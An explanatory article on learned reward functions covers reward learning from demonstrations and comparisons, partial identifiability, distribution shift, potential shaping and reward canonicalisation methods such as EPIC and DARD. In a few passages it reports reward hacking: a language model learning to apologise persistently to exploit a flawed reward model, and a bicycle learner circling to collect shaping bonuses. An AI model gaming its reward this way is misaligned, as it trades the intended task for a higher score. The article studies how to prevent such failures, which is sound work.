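# Preprocessing learned reward functions to handle ambiguity and distribution shift

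## Why a learned reward may need processing before use

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high score. The score comes from a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each thing the system does. This rule is easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) but not for most tasks outside games. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an older observation that the theory offers no guidance on which reward would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Engineers therefore fit a reward function to records of people doing the task or to people's judgements of attempts at it. The result is a learned reward function. For language models, it is usually a neural network and is commonly called a *reward model*.

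A learned reward can be badly wrong and still pass the obvious checks, so an engineer may want to work on it before using it to train a system. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses "preprocessing" to mean rewriting a learned reward as a simpler one that ranks behaviours the same way, so that a person can spot mistakes in it. Other methods fix the reward's scale, pick the version most likely to work in a new environment, or remove features that only happened to accompany good behaviour in the data. Some of these methods preserve how the reward ranks behaviours, while others change the ranking on purpose.

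### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with three doors. Doors B and C open straight into rooms B and C. Door A opens into an empty lobby, and room A is one step further on. The robot's location is the *state*, and anything it does there, such as opening door B, is an *action*. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. If every door works, these are all 0 or 1. If door B jams one time in ten, opening it leads to room B with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the corridor with probability 0.1. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions.

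The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. Say the robot's user gives 10 for entering room A, 6 for room B and 0 for room C or the lobby, and the run ends once the robot is in a room. Later rewards count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum

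R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, going to room A returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, room B returns 6 and room C returns 0, so the best policy is to go to A. *Regret* is the true return lost by optimising one reward function instead of another. If optimising a faulty learned reward led the robot to B, the regret would be 9 − 6 = 3.

Language models fit a simplified version of the same scheme. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action, with each prompt independent of the others. A run then lasts one step, the reward is a score r(x, y), and discounting and transition dynamics are unnecessary.

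### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the case of an expert who supplies example routes through a city. Behaviour cloning would learn to copy the expert's choice at each junction. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the routes, in the hope that the reward will still make sense on streets the expert never drove. The algorithm proposes a reward, works out how someone pursuing it would behave, compares that with the record, adjusts the reward and goes round again. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the usual model of the demonstrator is probabilistic:

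P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, the sum runs over all actions b available in s, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used the method at scale, fitting a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improving the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

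The other main source of data is comparisons. A person sees two attempts at the same task and picks the better one. For language models the attempts are two responses to one prompt, and the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

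Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues explain that, in practice, engineers build the reward model by replacing the last layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number.

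*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) measured how much of the space of possible rewards demonstrations and comparisons each rule out. With a budget of five queries in one test environment, demonstrations ruled out more, because a single demonstration implies that the chosen path was at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison yields one inequality. With unlimited data, comparisons ruled out more, because they can rank the whole range of behaviour, including behaviour that no competent demonstrator would produce.

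Neither kind of data contains a reward, so every method has to assume some link between what people do or say and what they want. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that these assumptions are partly claims about human psychology, which nobody should expect to get exactly right. The exponential formula for demonstrators and the Bradley-Terry formula for judges are two such assumptions.

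### Ambiguity and error

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a fault in a learned reward. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model learns to rank A first, C second and B third. As long as the system can reach A, it goes there and nobody notices the error.

Suppose the learned reward in the corridor is 10 for room A, 6 for room C and 0 for room B. The robot goes to A and earns a true return of 9, with zero regret. If door A is then locked, the robot follows the learned reward to room C and earns a true return of 0, when room B would have given 6. This is the worst available outcome, even though the same learned reward led to the best choice while door A was open.

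The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This method can produce false positives, as the locked door example shows, because many rewards lead to the right behaviour in the test environment but only a few of them match what the user wants. It also produces false negatives when the reward is fine but the training run fails to optimise it. Jenner and Gleave add that training a policy can take a lot of computation, which makes this a slow way to choose between several candidate rewards.

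How might the learned reward have come to swap B and C? There are two quite different histories, and they call for different remedies.

In one, the data are demonstrations from somebody who always goes to room A. Any reward that puts A far enough ahead fits the data perfectly, however it ranks B and C, and more trips to A would add no information. (Occasional mistakes would help. Under the exponential formula above, a fallible demonstrator who prefers B to C goes to B more often than to C, which reveals the ranking.) This is ambiguity, or *partial identifiability*, which means that even unlimited data leave several reward functions possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly what remains ambiguous for many common types of data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability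 in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the set of remaining candidates the feasible set, and points out that most existing methods, including the most popular ones, pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the true reward.

In the other history, the data are comparisons. The judges compared A with B and A with C hundreds of times, but B with C only twice, and both times somebody clicked the wrong button. The learned reward now contains an error where there was little data, and a few dozen more comparisons of B with C would very probably correct it.

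Ambiguity can be so extreme that a reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but contains only a copy of the demonstrator's habits. Rawat and Rust point out that, under the exponential model, such a reward can always be constructed by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator took it. Optimising this reward, with the same allowance for randomness that the model makes for the demonstrator, reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. This holds under any other transition dynamics too, because the value of every future state is zero and so the future never affects the choice. A robot trained on this reward would keep trying door A after somebody had locked it.

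Comparison data also leave the reward ambiguous, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on score differences within a prompt. Scores of 3 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 103 and 101. If a reward model gives 5 to an answer about cooking and 2 to an answer about tax, we cannot conclude from the comparison data that the cooking answer was better.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ranking of its responses, and in control tasks, potential shaping is also harmless. Skalse and colleagues found that the ambiguity of most data sources makes no difference if the only aim is to compute the best policy for the environment the data came from. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which reveal the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. For example, knowing that A beats B and B beats C isn't enough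 to determine whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C.

Where ambiguity matters, more data of the same kind will not remove it, because some of it is, as Larian and colleagues put it, "structural rather than data-driven". Different data may remove it. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone act in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. Processing a learned reward cannot supply the missing information, but it can replace an arbitrary choice among the rewards that fit the data with a considered one.

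### Two kinds of distribution shift

Both faults can stay hidden until the system meets situations unlike those in the data. This is generally called *distribution shift*, a term that covers at least two different things. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue for distinguishing a change in the transition dynamics from a case where the environment stays the same but the policy reaches regions that the data barely covered. They also found that methods that coped with one kind of change often ranked differently under another, so evidence of robustness to one kind does not carry over to the other.

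The locked door is a change in the dynamics, as is moving a robot from a simulator to a real floor. Ambiguity is most harmful after such a change, because rewards that imply the same behaviour in the old environment can imply different behaviour in the new one. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of data sources, a reward can fit the training data perfectly and still have any expected value in the new environment for the states and actions whose dynamics changed. A perfect fit in one environment therefore does not guarantee that the reward will be right in another. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, and it shows what is possible rather than what a typical learning algorithm will do.

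Optimisation causes the other shift, even if nothing in the world changes. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses from one version of a language model. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, and it starts to produce responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model in training learned to apologise persistently, its rewards rose, and the training run collapsed.

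A low average error does not prevent this. If a reward model scores ninety-nine of a hundred responses to a prompt correctly, all between 0 and 5, and overrates one worthless response by ten points, its average error is a tenth of a point, but picking the highest score selects the worthless response every time. Ordinary training also favors overrated responses, though less abruptly. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the *reference policy*. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, where β now sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its probability relative to the others by about 150. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, conclude that small prediction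 error on the reference policy's responses does not by itself control the value of the resulting policy.

A held-out test set has the same weakness. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, note that it can validate a reward only on the distribution its examples came from, and that optimising the reward necessarily moves the policy off that distribution.

How much a learned reward degrades has to be measured in each case, and sometimes it degrades little. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a small language model against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and checking all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key. The judge's probabilities differed from the true success rates by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model, and its average reward never rose above the true accuracy.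 This is good evidence that a reward can stay accurate as the policy changes, but the questions had checkable answers, and reward models matter most where no answer key exists.

Work on a learned reward follows a rough order. An engineer first decides which rewards count as equivalent for the intended use, then converts the learned reward to a standard form so that rewards that give the same preference ordering look the same. The engineer can then compare rewards, estimate the regret of relying on one of them, and rewrite it in a form that a person can inspect. If the system will face new dynamics, the engineer next has to choose among the rewards that fit the data. For language models, the engineer also has to adjust the scale of the scores and remove spurious features. These steps can change how the reward ranks responses.

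## Choosing which rewards to treat as equivalent

Before simplifying or comparing learned rewards, an engineer must decide which differences between them matter. If the engineer cares only about the best policy for one environment, any change that keeps that policy best is harmless. A stricter and more common standard is to call two rewards equivalent when they rank all policies the same way by expected return.

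In the corridor, the learned reward that swapped rooms B and C (10, 0, 6 instead of 10, 6, 0) kept the same best policy but changed the order of the other policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole order because practical training algorithms often fail to find the best policy, in which case the ranking of the others matters.

### Three changes that preserve the order

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

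R′(s, a, s′) = c · R(s, a, s′)

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. Writing P(s′ | s, a) for the transition dynamics, the condition for every state and action is

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

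Suppose door B jams one time in ten. Opening it earns 6 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, an average of 5.4. Changing the reward to 5 for getting into the room and 9 for getting stuck keeps the average at 5.4. Every policy's expected return stays the same, though someone reading the new reward might think the robot was supposed to get stuck. Redistribution can also give any reward to a transition that never happens, such as opening door C and arriving in room A.

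*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Engineers use shaping to speed up learning. If a task gives a reward only at the end, a learner may take a long time to earn it, so shaping adds rewards for progress along the way. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how this went wrong for Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998. They rewarded a system learning to ride a bicycle for heading towards a goal but did not punish it for heading away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move gives a reward of −1, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then give a total reward of 1, and the learner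 can repeat this forever. Potentials that rise by 3 with each step towards the goal give the same bonus but subtract it for each step back, so the round trip totals −2, as it did without any bonus.

The same cancellation happens along every course of events. If the system passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

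The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. With γ below 1 and finitely many states, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Writing G for the original return and G′ for the new one,

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Shaping therefore changes the return of every run from a given start by the same amount, whatever the system does. If the start is random, every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the starting states, which no policy can influence. A state that ends the run needs a potential of zero, because otherwise shaping would reward or penalize the system for stopping there.

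Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with every potential set to −k/(1 − γ). The original and shifted rewards are equivalent only if runs never end. If runs can end early, a positive k favours policies that delay the ending.

### A chain of three states

A simple example has three states, A, B and G, with G as the goal. In A and B the system can stay or advance to the next state, and once in G it remains there. The discount factor is 0.9. Moving from B to G earns 1 and every other transition earns 0. We then shape this reward with potentials of 2 for A, 5 for B and 0 for G.

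| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Stay in G | 0 | 0 |

Advancing from A to the goal returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 before shaping and 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1 after it. Staying in A forever returns 0 before shaping and −0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = −2 after it. Moving to B and staying there also goes from 0 to −2. Shaping lowers each return by 2, the potential of A, so advancing to the goal is still the best policy.

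The shaped reward nevertheless looks wrong. It gives −4 for reaching the goal and +2.5 for getting halfway, so a person checking it line by line could reasonably conclude that the system had learned to avoid the goal.

### Whether other changes are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping, which adds a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), preserves optimal policies. They also proved that any other bonus changes which policies are optimal for some combination of dynamics and original reward. Only shaping bonuses are therefore safe in every environment and with every reward. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, extended this result by showing that certain kinds of partial knowledge about the dynamics do not make any other bonus safe.

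Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the system can reach every state.

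The "if" direction follows from the reasoning above. For the "only if" direction, we can describe each policy by the expected number of times it makes each transition, with later occurrences discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its transition, so it is a linear function of the counts. Two linear functions that put all policies in the same order can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The factor corresponds to scaling the rewards. The constant comes from a change to the rewards that adds the same amount to every policy's return, and any such change is a combination of shaping and redistribution.

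Under the theorem, only a small part of a reward function affects the order of policies. A reward for the chain is a list of 18 numbers, one for each combination of three states, two actions and three next states. Redistribution accounts for 12 of these 18 dimensions and the potentials for another three. Three dimensions remain, one for each state, and only the proportions between their values affect the order, because positive scaling leaves it unchanged.

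If only the optimal policies matter, a much larger class of changes is safe. Skalse and Abate call these *optimality-preserving transformations*. The engineer picks any number Ψ(s) for each state, to serve as its new value, and then chooses any reward R′ that satisfies

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when action a was optimal in state s under the old reward. Optimal actions achieve the new value and the others fall short of it, by any amount the engineer likes. That freedom is why the corridor rewards 10, 6, 0 and 10, 0, 6 belong to the same class under this looser standard.

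### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

The same transformations describe the ambiguity in learned rewards. If a transformation would not have changed the data, no learning algorithm can use the data to tell the original reward and the transformed one apart. Skalse and colleagues identified these transformations for the main data sources, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator follows the exponential formula given earlier, while a *maximum-entropy* demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus at each step for choosing unpredictably. A "fragment" is any stretch of behaviour, including a single transition or none at all, and a "complete run" begins at a starting state and continues indefinitely.

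| Data | What stays undetermined | Is the order of policies settled in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator who takes all the optimal actions | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Generally not, only which policies are optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Maximum-entropy demonstrator | Shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
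| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least scaling and rewards of impossible transitions, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of individual rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least scaling, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable transitions | Not always |
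| Comparisons of gambles over complete runs | Scaling, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |

Noisy judges reveal more than perfect ones in these models because their error rate depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose the runs to rooms A, B and C are worth 9, 6 and 0 to one person and 9, 1 and 0 to another. If both judged perfectly, they would give identical answers. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first person would choose C over B about once in 400 comparisons and the second more than once in four. Inferring values from error rates relies heavily on the assumed form of the noise and on having a great deal of data. For example, distinguishing a gap of 6 from a gap of 7 requires distinguishing an error rate of 0.25 per cent from one of 0.09 per cent.

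Perfect demonstrations provide the least information about how the reward ranks policies. They may not even identify all the optimal policies, because a demonstrator who always picks one of two equally good actions doesn't reveal that the other is just as good.

The Boltzmann-rational model determines the scale of the reward only because the engineer has assumed a value for β, the demonstrator's reliability. If that value is wrong, the learned reward is multiplied by a positive constant, which doesn't change the order of policies. Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only kind of mistake in the Boltzmann-rational model that is guaranteed to preserve the order. Even a slight error in the discount factor or transition dynamics can cause a very large error in the learned reward.

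### Matching the class to the use

If the system will run in the environment where it learned its reward, the engineer can treat all three changes as harmless. If the dynamics may change, redistribution is no longer safe, because it preserves average rewards only under the original transition probabilities.

That leaves shaping and scaling. Skalse and Abate showed that these are the only changes that preserve preferences between all probability distributions over courses of events from a given start. This is slightly stricter than preserving the order of policies under every set of dynamics. They give the example of a reward that is zero except for one action, which gives 1 if the system stays where it is and 0.5 if it moves on. Swapping the two values is neither shaping nor scaling, but both versions rank policies by how much they use that action, whatever the dynamics, because its average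 reward is always positive. This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, which concerns bonuses that are safe with every original reward. Exceptions like this seem too special to rely on, so an engineer who does not know the future dynamics should count only shaping and scaling as harmless.

This helps to explain the reward described by Rawat and Rust that merely copies a demonstrator's habits by paying the logarithm of each action's probability. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, that logarithm is

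log P(a | s) = (1/α) [Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) − V(s)]

where α is the weight on the bonus for unpredictability and V(s) is the best achievable return from state s with the bonus included. The right-hand side is the true reward after shaping with V as the potential, averaging over next states and scaling by 1/α. In the original environment it is therefore equivalent to the true reward. Once somebody locks a door the equivalence can fail, because the averages were worked out with the door open.

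Shaping has its own weakness because it depends on the discount factor. Suppose an engineer takes the shaped reward for the chain, built with a discount factor of 0.9, and optimises it with one of 0.8. Advancing to the goal now returns 2.5 + 0.8 × (−4) = −0.7. Going to B and staying there returns 2.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5 / 0.2) = 0.5, so the system stops one step short of the goal. Under the original reward, advancing would still be best, with a return of 0.8 against 0. Skalse and Abate proved that any change in the discount factor, however small, can have this effect if the potentials are large enough, except in environments where the system's actions do not affect what happens next.

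The choice is simpler for language models because a run lasts one step. There is no next state to move reward to or from, so shaping adds a number that depends only on the prompt. Two reward models are equivalent if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a shift for each prompt.

### What an equivalent reward can and cannot change

If a learned reward ranks an unwanted behaviour above the one its user wants, every equivalent reward does too, by definition. A perfect optimiser, which always finds a policy with the highest expected return, therefore has the same optimal policies to choose from whichever of these rewards it receives, in every environment the equivalence covers. If the robot's reward wrongly ranks room C above room B, shaping or scaling that reward will not send the robot to B when door A is locked.

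Equivalent rewards can still have different effects when optimisation is imperfect. In the chain, a learner that looks only one step ahead advances from A under the shaped reward, because 2.5 is more than −0.2, but then stays in B forever, because −0.5 is more than −4. If the potentials are instead the best achievable return from each state, which is 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for G, advancing earns 0 in both states, while staying earns −0.09 in A and −0.1 in B. The same learner then goes straight to the goal. Klassen notes that potentials of this kind make learning easy. Calculating them exactly would mean solving the task first, but Ng and colleagues described ways to approximate them from the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed.

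Stopping runs early can also expose differences between rewards treated as equivalent. If training ends every run after two steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) has no time to shrink towards zero. With potentials of 2, 5 and 0, moving to B and waiting there returns 2.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 2.05, while reaching the goal returns −1.1. Even a learner that optimises these short runs perfectly will therefore stop at B.

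Several common algorithms keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for such algorithms, a learner receiving shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials already added to its estimates. Shaping in these algorithms is therefore a choice of initial estimates, which can speed up or slow down learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

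Real training is always imperfect, so shaping can change what a trained system does, sometimes a lot. But these effects depend on the weaknesses of the particular learner, so the argument about perfect optimisers still matters in practice. Suppose the user wanted the system to avoid G. The potentials of 2, 5 and 0 would keep a one-step learner in B, but a better learner trained on the same reward would still go to G.

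Equivalent rewards also differ in how easy they are to read and compare. A person can see the purpose of the original chain reward at a glance, but probably not that of the shaped one. Comparing the two number by number would make them seem to differ almost everywhere, which is why rewards are converted to a canonical form first.

The choice between equivalent versions of a reward also matters when combining rewards. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each room cleaned and another deducts 2 for each vase broken. Cleaning three rooms and breaking one vase scores 1 in total, which is better than doing nothing. Doubling the second reward gives an equivalent reward on its own, but the total becomes −1, which is worse than doing nothing. Scale also matters when a reward is combined with a penalty for moving away from a language model's reference policy. Multiplying the reward model's scores by ten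 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the strength of the penalty by ten.

Shaping does no harm when rewards are simply added together, because the potentials add up too. It can do harm when rewards are combined in other ways. Suppose an engineer scores each response by the lower of two reward models' scores. If the first response gets 3 and 1 and the second gets 2 and 2, the second wins by 2 to 1. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores for that prompt gives the first response 3 and 11 and the second 2 and 12, so the first wins by 3 to 2.

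Apart from these cases, an engineer who wants to reduce unwanted behaviour by changing the reward has to change how it ranks policies. The new ranking can still be consistent with the data. In the corridor, for example, the engineer can swap the rewards for rooms B and C without losing any accuracy on perfect demonstrations of going to A.

A correction to a learned reward cannot add preferences between policies without also reversing some. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that if two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, then either they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. A correction must therefore reverse the learned reward's ranking of at least one pair of policies, unless it leaves the whole ranking unchanged or gives all policies the same value. The engineer cannot tell from the learned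 reward alone whether that reversal fixes a mistake or introduces one. That requires other evidence, such as further human judgements, knowledge that some feature is spurious, or tests of what a policy does after training.

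## Converting a reward to a canonical form

The original and shaped rewards for the chain specify the same task, but almost all their values differ. Converting each reward to a *canonical form* removes such differences, just as reducing 4/6 and 10/15 to lowest terms gives 2/3 for both. The conversion is fixed and gives the same output for every reward in an equivalence class.

If somebody has shaped a reward, the engineer usually doesn't know the potentials and so cannot subtract them. The conversions below instead use the reward to compute a quantity that shifts with the potentials, and subtract that. They preserve scale, so doubling a reward doubles its canonical form. To remove scale as well, the engineer divides by some measure of the reward's overall size.

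### EPIC: averaging over all destinations

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first of these conversions as part of EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a method for measuring the distance between rewards. Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action U and arriving in a random state X:

M(s) = E[R(s, U, X)]

Let M̄ be the average of M(s) over the same distribution of states. The conversion is

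C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

Shaping with potentials Φ, whose average is Φ̄, changes M(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s). The changes to the four terms then add up to zero:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γM(s′) | −γΦ(s′) + γ²Φ̄ |
| −M(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γM̄ | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

In the chain, suppose X is equally likely to be A, B or G, and moving from B to G earns 1 whichever action causes it. Then M(B) is 1/3, M(A) and M(G) are 0, and M̄ is 1/9. The canonical reward for A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 1/3 − 0 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, and for B to G it is 1 + 0 − 1/3 − 0.1 = 0.567. For the shaped reward, M is 0.1 for A, −2.567 for B and 2.1 for G, averaging −0.122. Its canonical values are the same as the original reward's, with 2.5 − 2.31 − 0.1 + 0.11 = 0.2 for A to B and −4 + 1.89 + 2.567 + 0.11 = 0.567 for B to G.

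In a large environment, the engineer estimates the averages by sampling:

1. Draw a batch of transitions to convert from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of states and actions, independently of each other.
3. For each transition in the first batch, average the reward for going from s′ to each state in the second batch, using the action drawn with it. Do the same for s.
4. Combine the averages as in the formula. The last term is the same for every transition, so it can be left out if the next step is a correlation.

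The number of reward evaluations is roughly the product of the two batch sizes. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples per batch, or about 1.07 billion evaluations. A rougher version with 4,096 samples per batch needed about 17 million and completed 25 comparisons on a simple task in 17 seconds.

EPIC doesn't require the transition dynamics, but as a result it averages over moves that cannot happen. In the chain, moving directly from A to G is impossible, so the training data contain no examples of it, and a learned reward could give it any value. Suppose a learned reward gives it 10 and otherwise matches the original. M(A) rises to 3.333 and M̄ to 1.222, so the canonical reward for A to B drops from 0.2 to 0 + 0.3 − 3.333 − 1.1 = −4.13, even though the two rewards agree on every possible move.

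The converted reward still ranks policies correctly, because EPIC has only added shaping to it. The damage is to the comparison. Gleave and colleagues proved that changing the reward for one transition, from x to x′ by action u, by an amount λ shifts EPIC's correction by at most

λ(1 + γp(x)) q(u) p(x′)

where p and q are the probabilities of sampling each state and action. Here the 10 applies whatever the action, so q adds up to 1 and the shift is 10 × 1.3 × 1/3 = 4.33. With a thousand equally likely states it would be only about 0.01, which is why Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling broadly.

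Broad sampling helps much less if the reward model is wrong about most impossible moves, and in large environments most moves are impossible. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, whose 100 cells make 10,000 pairs of start and destination. A robot that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of those moves.

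However, the 10 would matter a lot if somebody built a shortcut from A to G, because a system trained on the learned reward would then take the shortcut to get a reward that nobody intended. EPIC's sensitivity to impossible moves is therefore a fault if the dynamics stay the same, but if they might change, it is useful as a warning about unintended rewards like this one.

### DARD: sampling destinations from the dynamics

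Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a reward model's score for a home robot teleporting across a room is likely to be arbitrary. Their method, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), replaces most of EPIC's random destinations with states that the system could actually reach. Let X′ be a state reached from s by a random action, and X″ a state reached from s′ by a random action:

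C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, X″) − R(s, U, X′) − γR(X′, U, X″)]

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The term for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′) but leaves γ²Φ(X″), and the term for leaving s cancels −Φ(s) but leaves −γΦ(X′). The final term cancels both leftovers.

To apply DARD, the engineer needs a *transition model*, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. It can be a simulator or a neural network trained on recorded moves. For each transition, the engineer uses the model to predict where a range of actions from s and from s′ would lead, then averages the rewards. Wulfe and colleagues used an evenly spaced grid of actions because a policy in training may try almost any action. The model only has to predict one step at a time, so its errors don't build up.

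The final term can still include an impossible transition, because X′ follows s while X″ follows s′, and X″ may not be reachable from X′ in one step. For the transition from A to B, X′ is A or B and X″ is B or G. If the engineer samples the two independently, a quarter of the pairs are the impossible transition from A to G. DARD gives 0.225 for A to B under both the plain and the shaped reward, but −2.025 if the learned reward assigns 10 to the transition from A to G.

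Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found that it made little difference to the learned rewards they tested. This is plausible for physical tasks, where X′ and X″ are usually close together and the reward model has probably been trained on similar transitions. The chain is a harsh test, with only three states and a very large error.

A more serious limitation is that DARD's output may not be equivalent to its input. Skalse and colleagues point out that the final term depends on s and s′ jointly, which potential shaping never does, so it is unclear whether the output ranks policies as the input did. In the chain, the ranking changes. Under the original reward, staying in A forever and moving to B and staying there both return 0. DARD gives 0 for each step waiting in A and −0.275 for each step waiting in B, so the returns become 0 and 0.225 + 0.9 × (−0.275 / 0.1) = −2.25. An engineer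 can use DARD to compare rewards but should not train a system on its output.

DARD also works poorly when all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, as when a robot takes tiny steps and its reward is its distance from a target. DARD then subtracts nearly equal numbers, and the result is mostly the reward model's noise.

### Value-Adjusted Levelling: subtracting the value of a fixed policy

*STARC* (STAndardised Reward Comparison) is a family of reward distances whose canonical forms must remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping. The simplest conversion that Skalse and colleagues propose for the family is *Value-Adjusted Levelling*. The engineer picks any policy π and works out V^π(s), the expected return from following π from state s onwards. The conversion is

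C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, X′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(X′)]

where X′ now stands for the next state after action a in state s, drawn from the transition dynamics.

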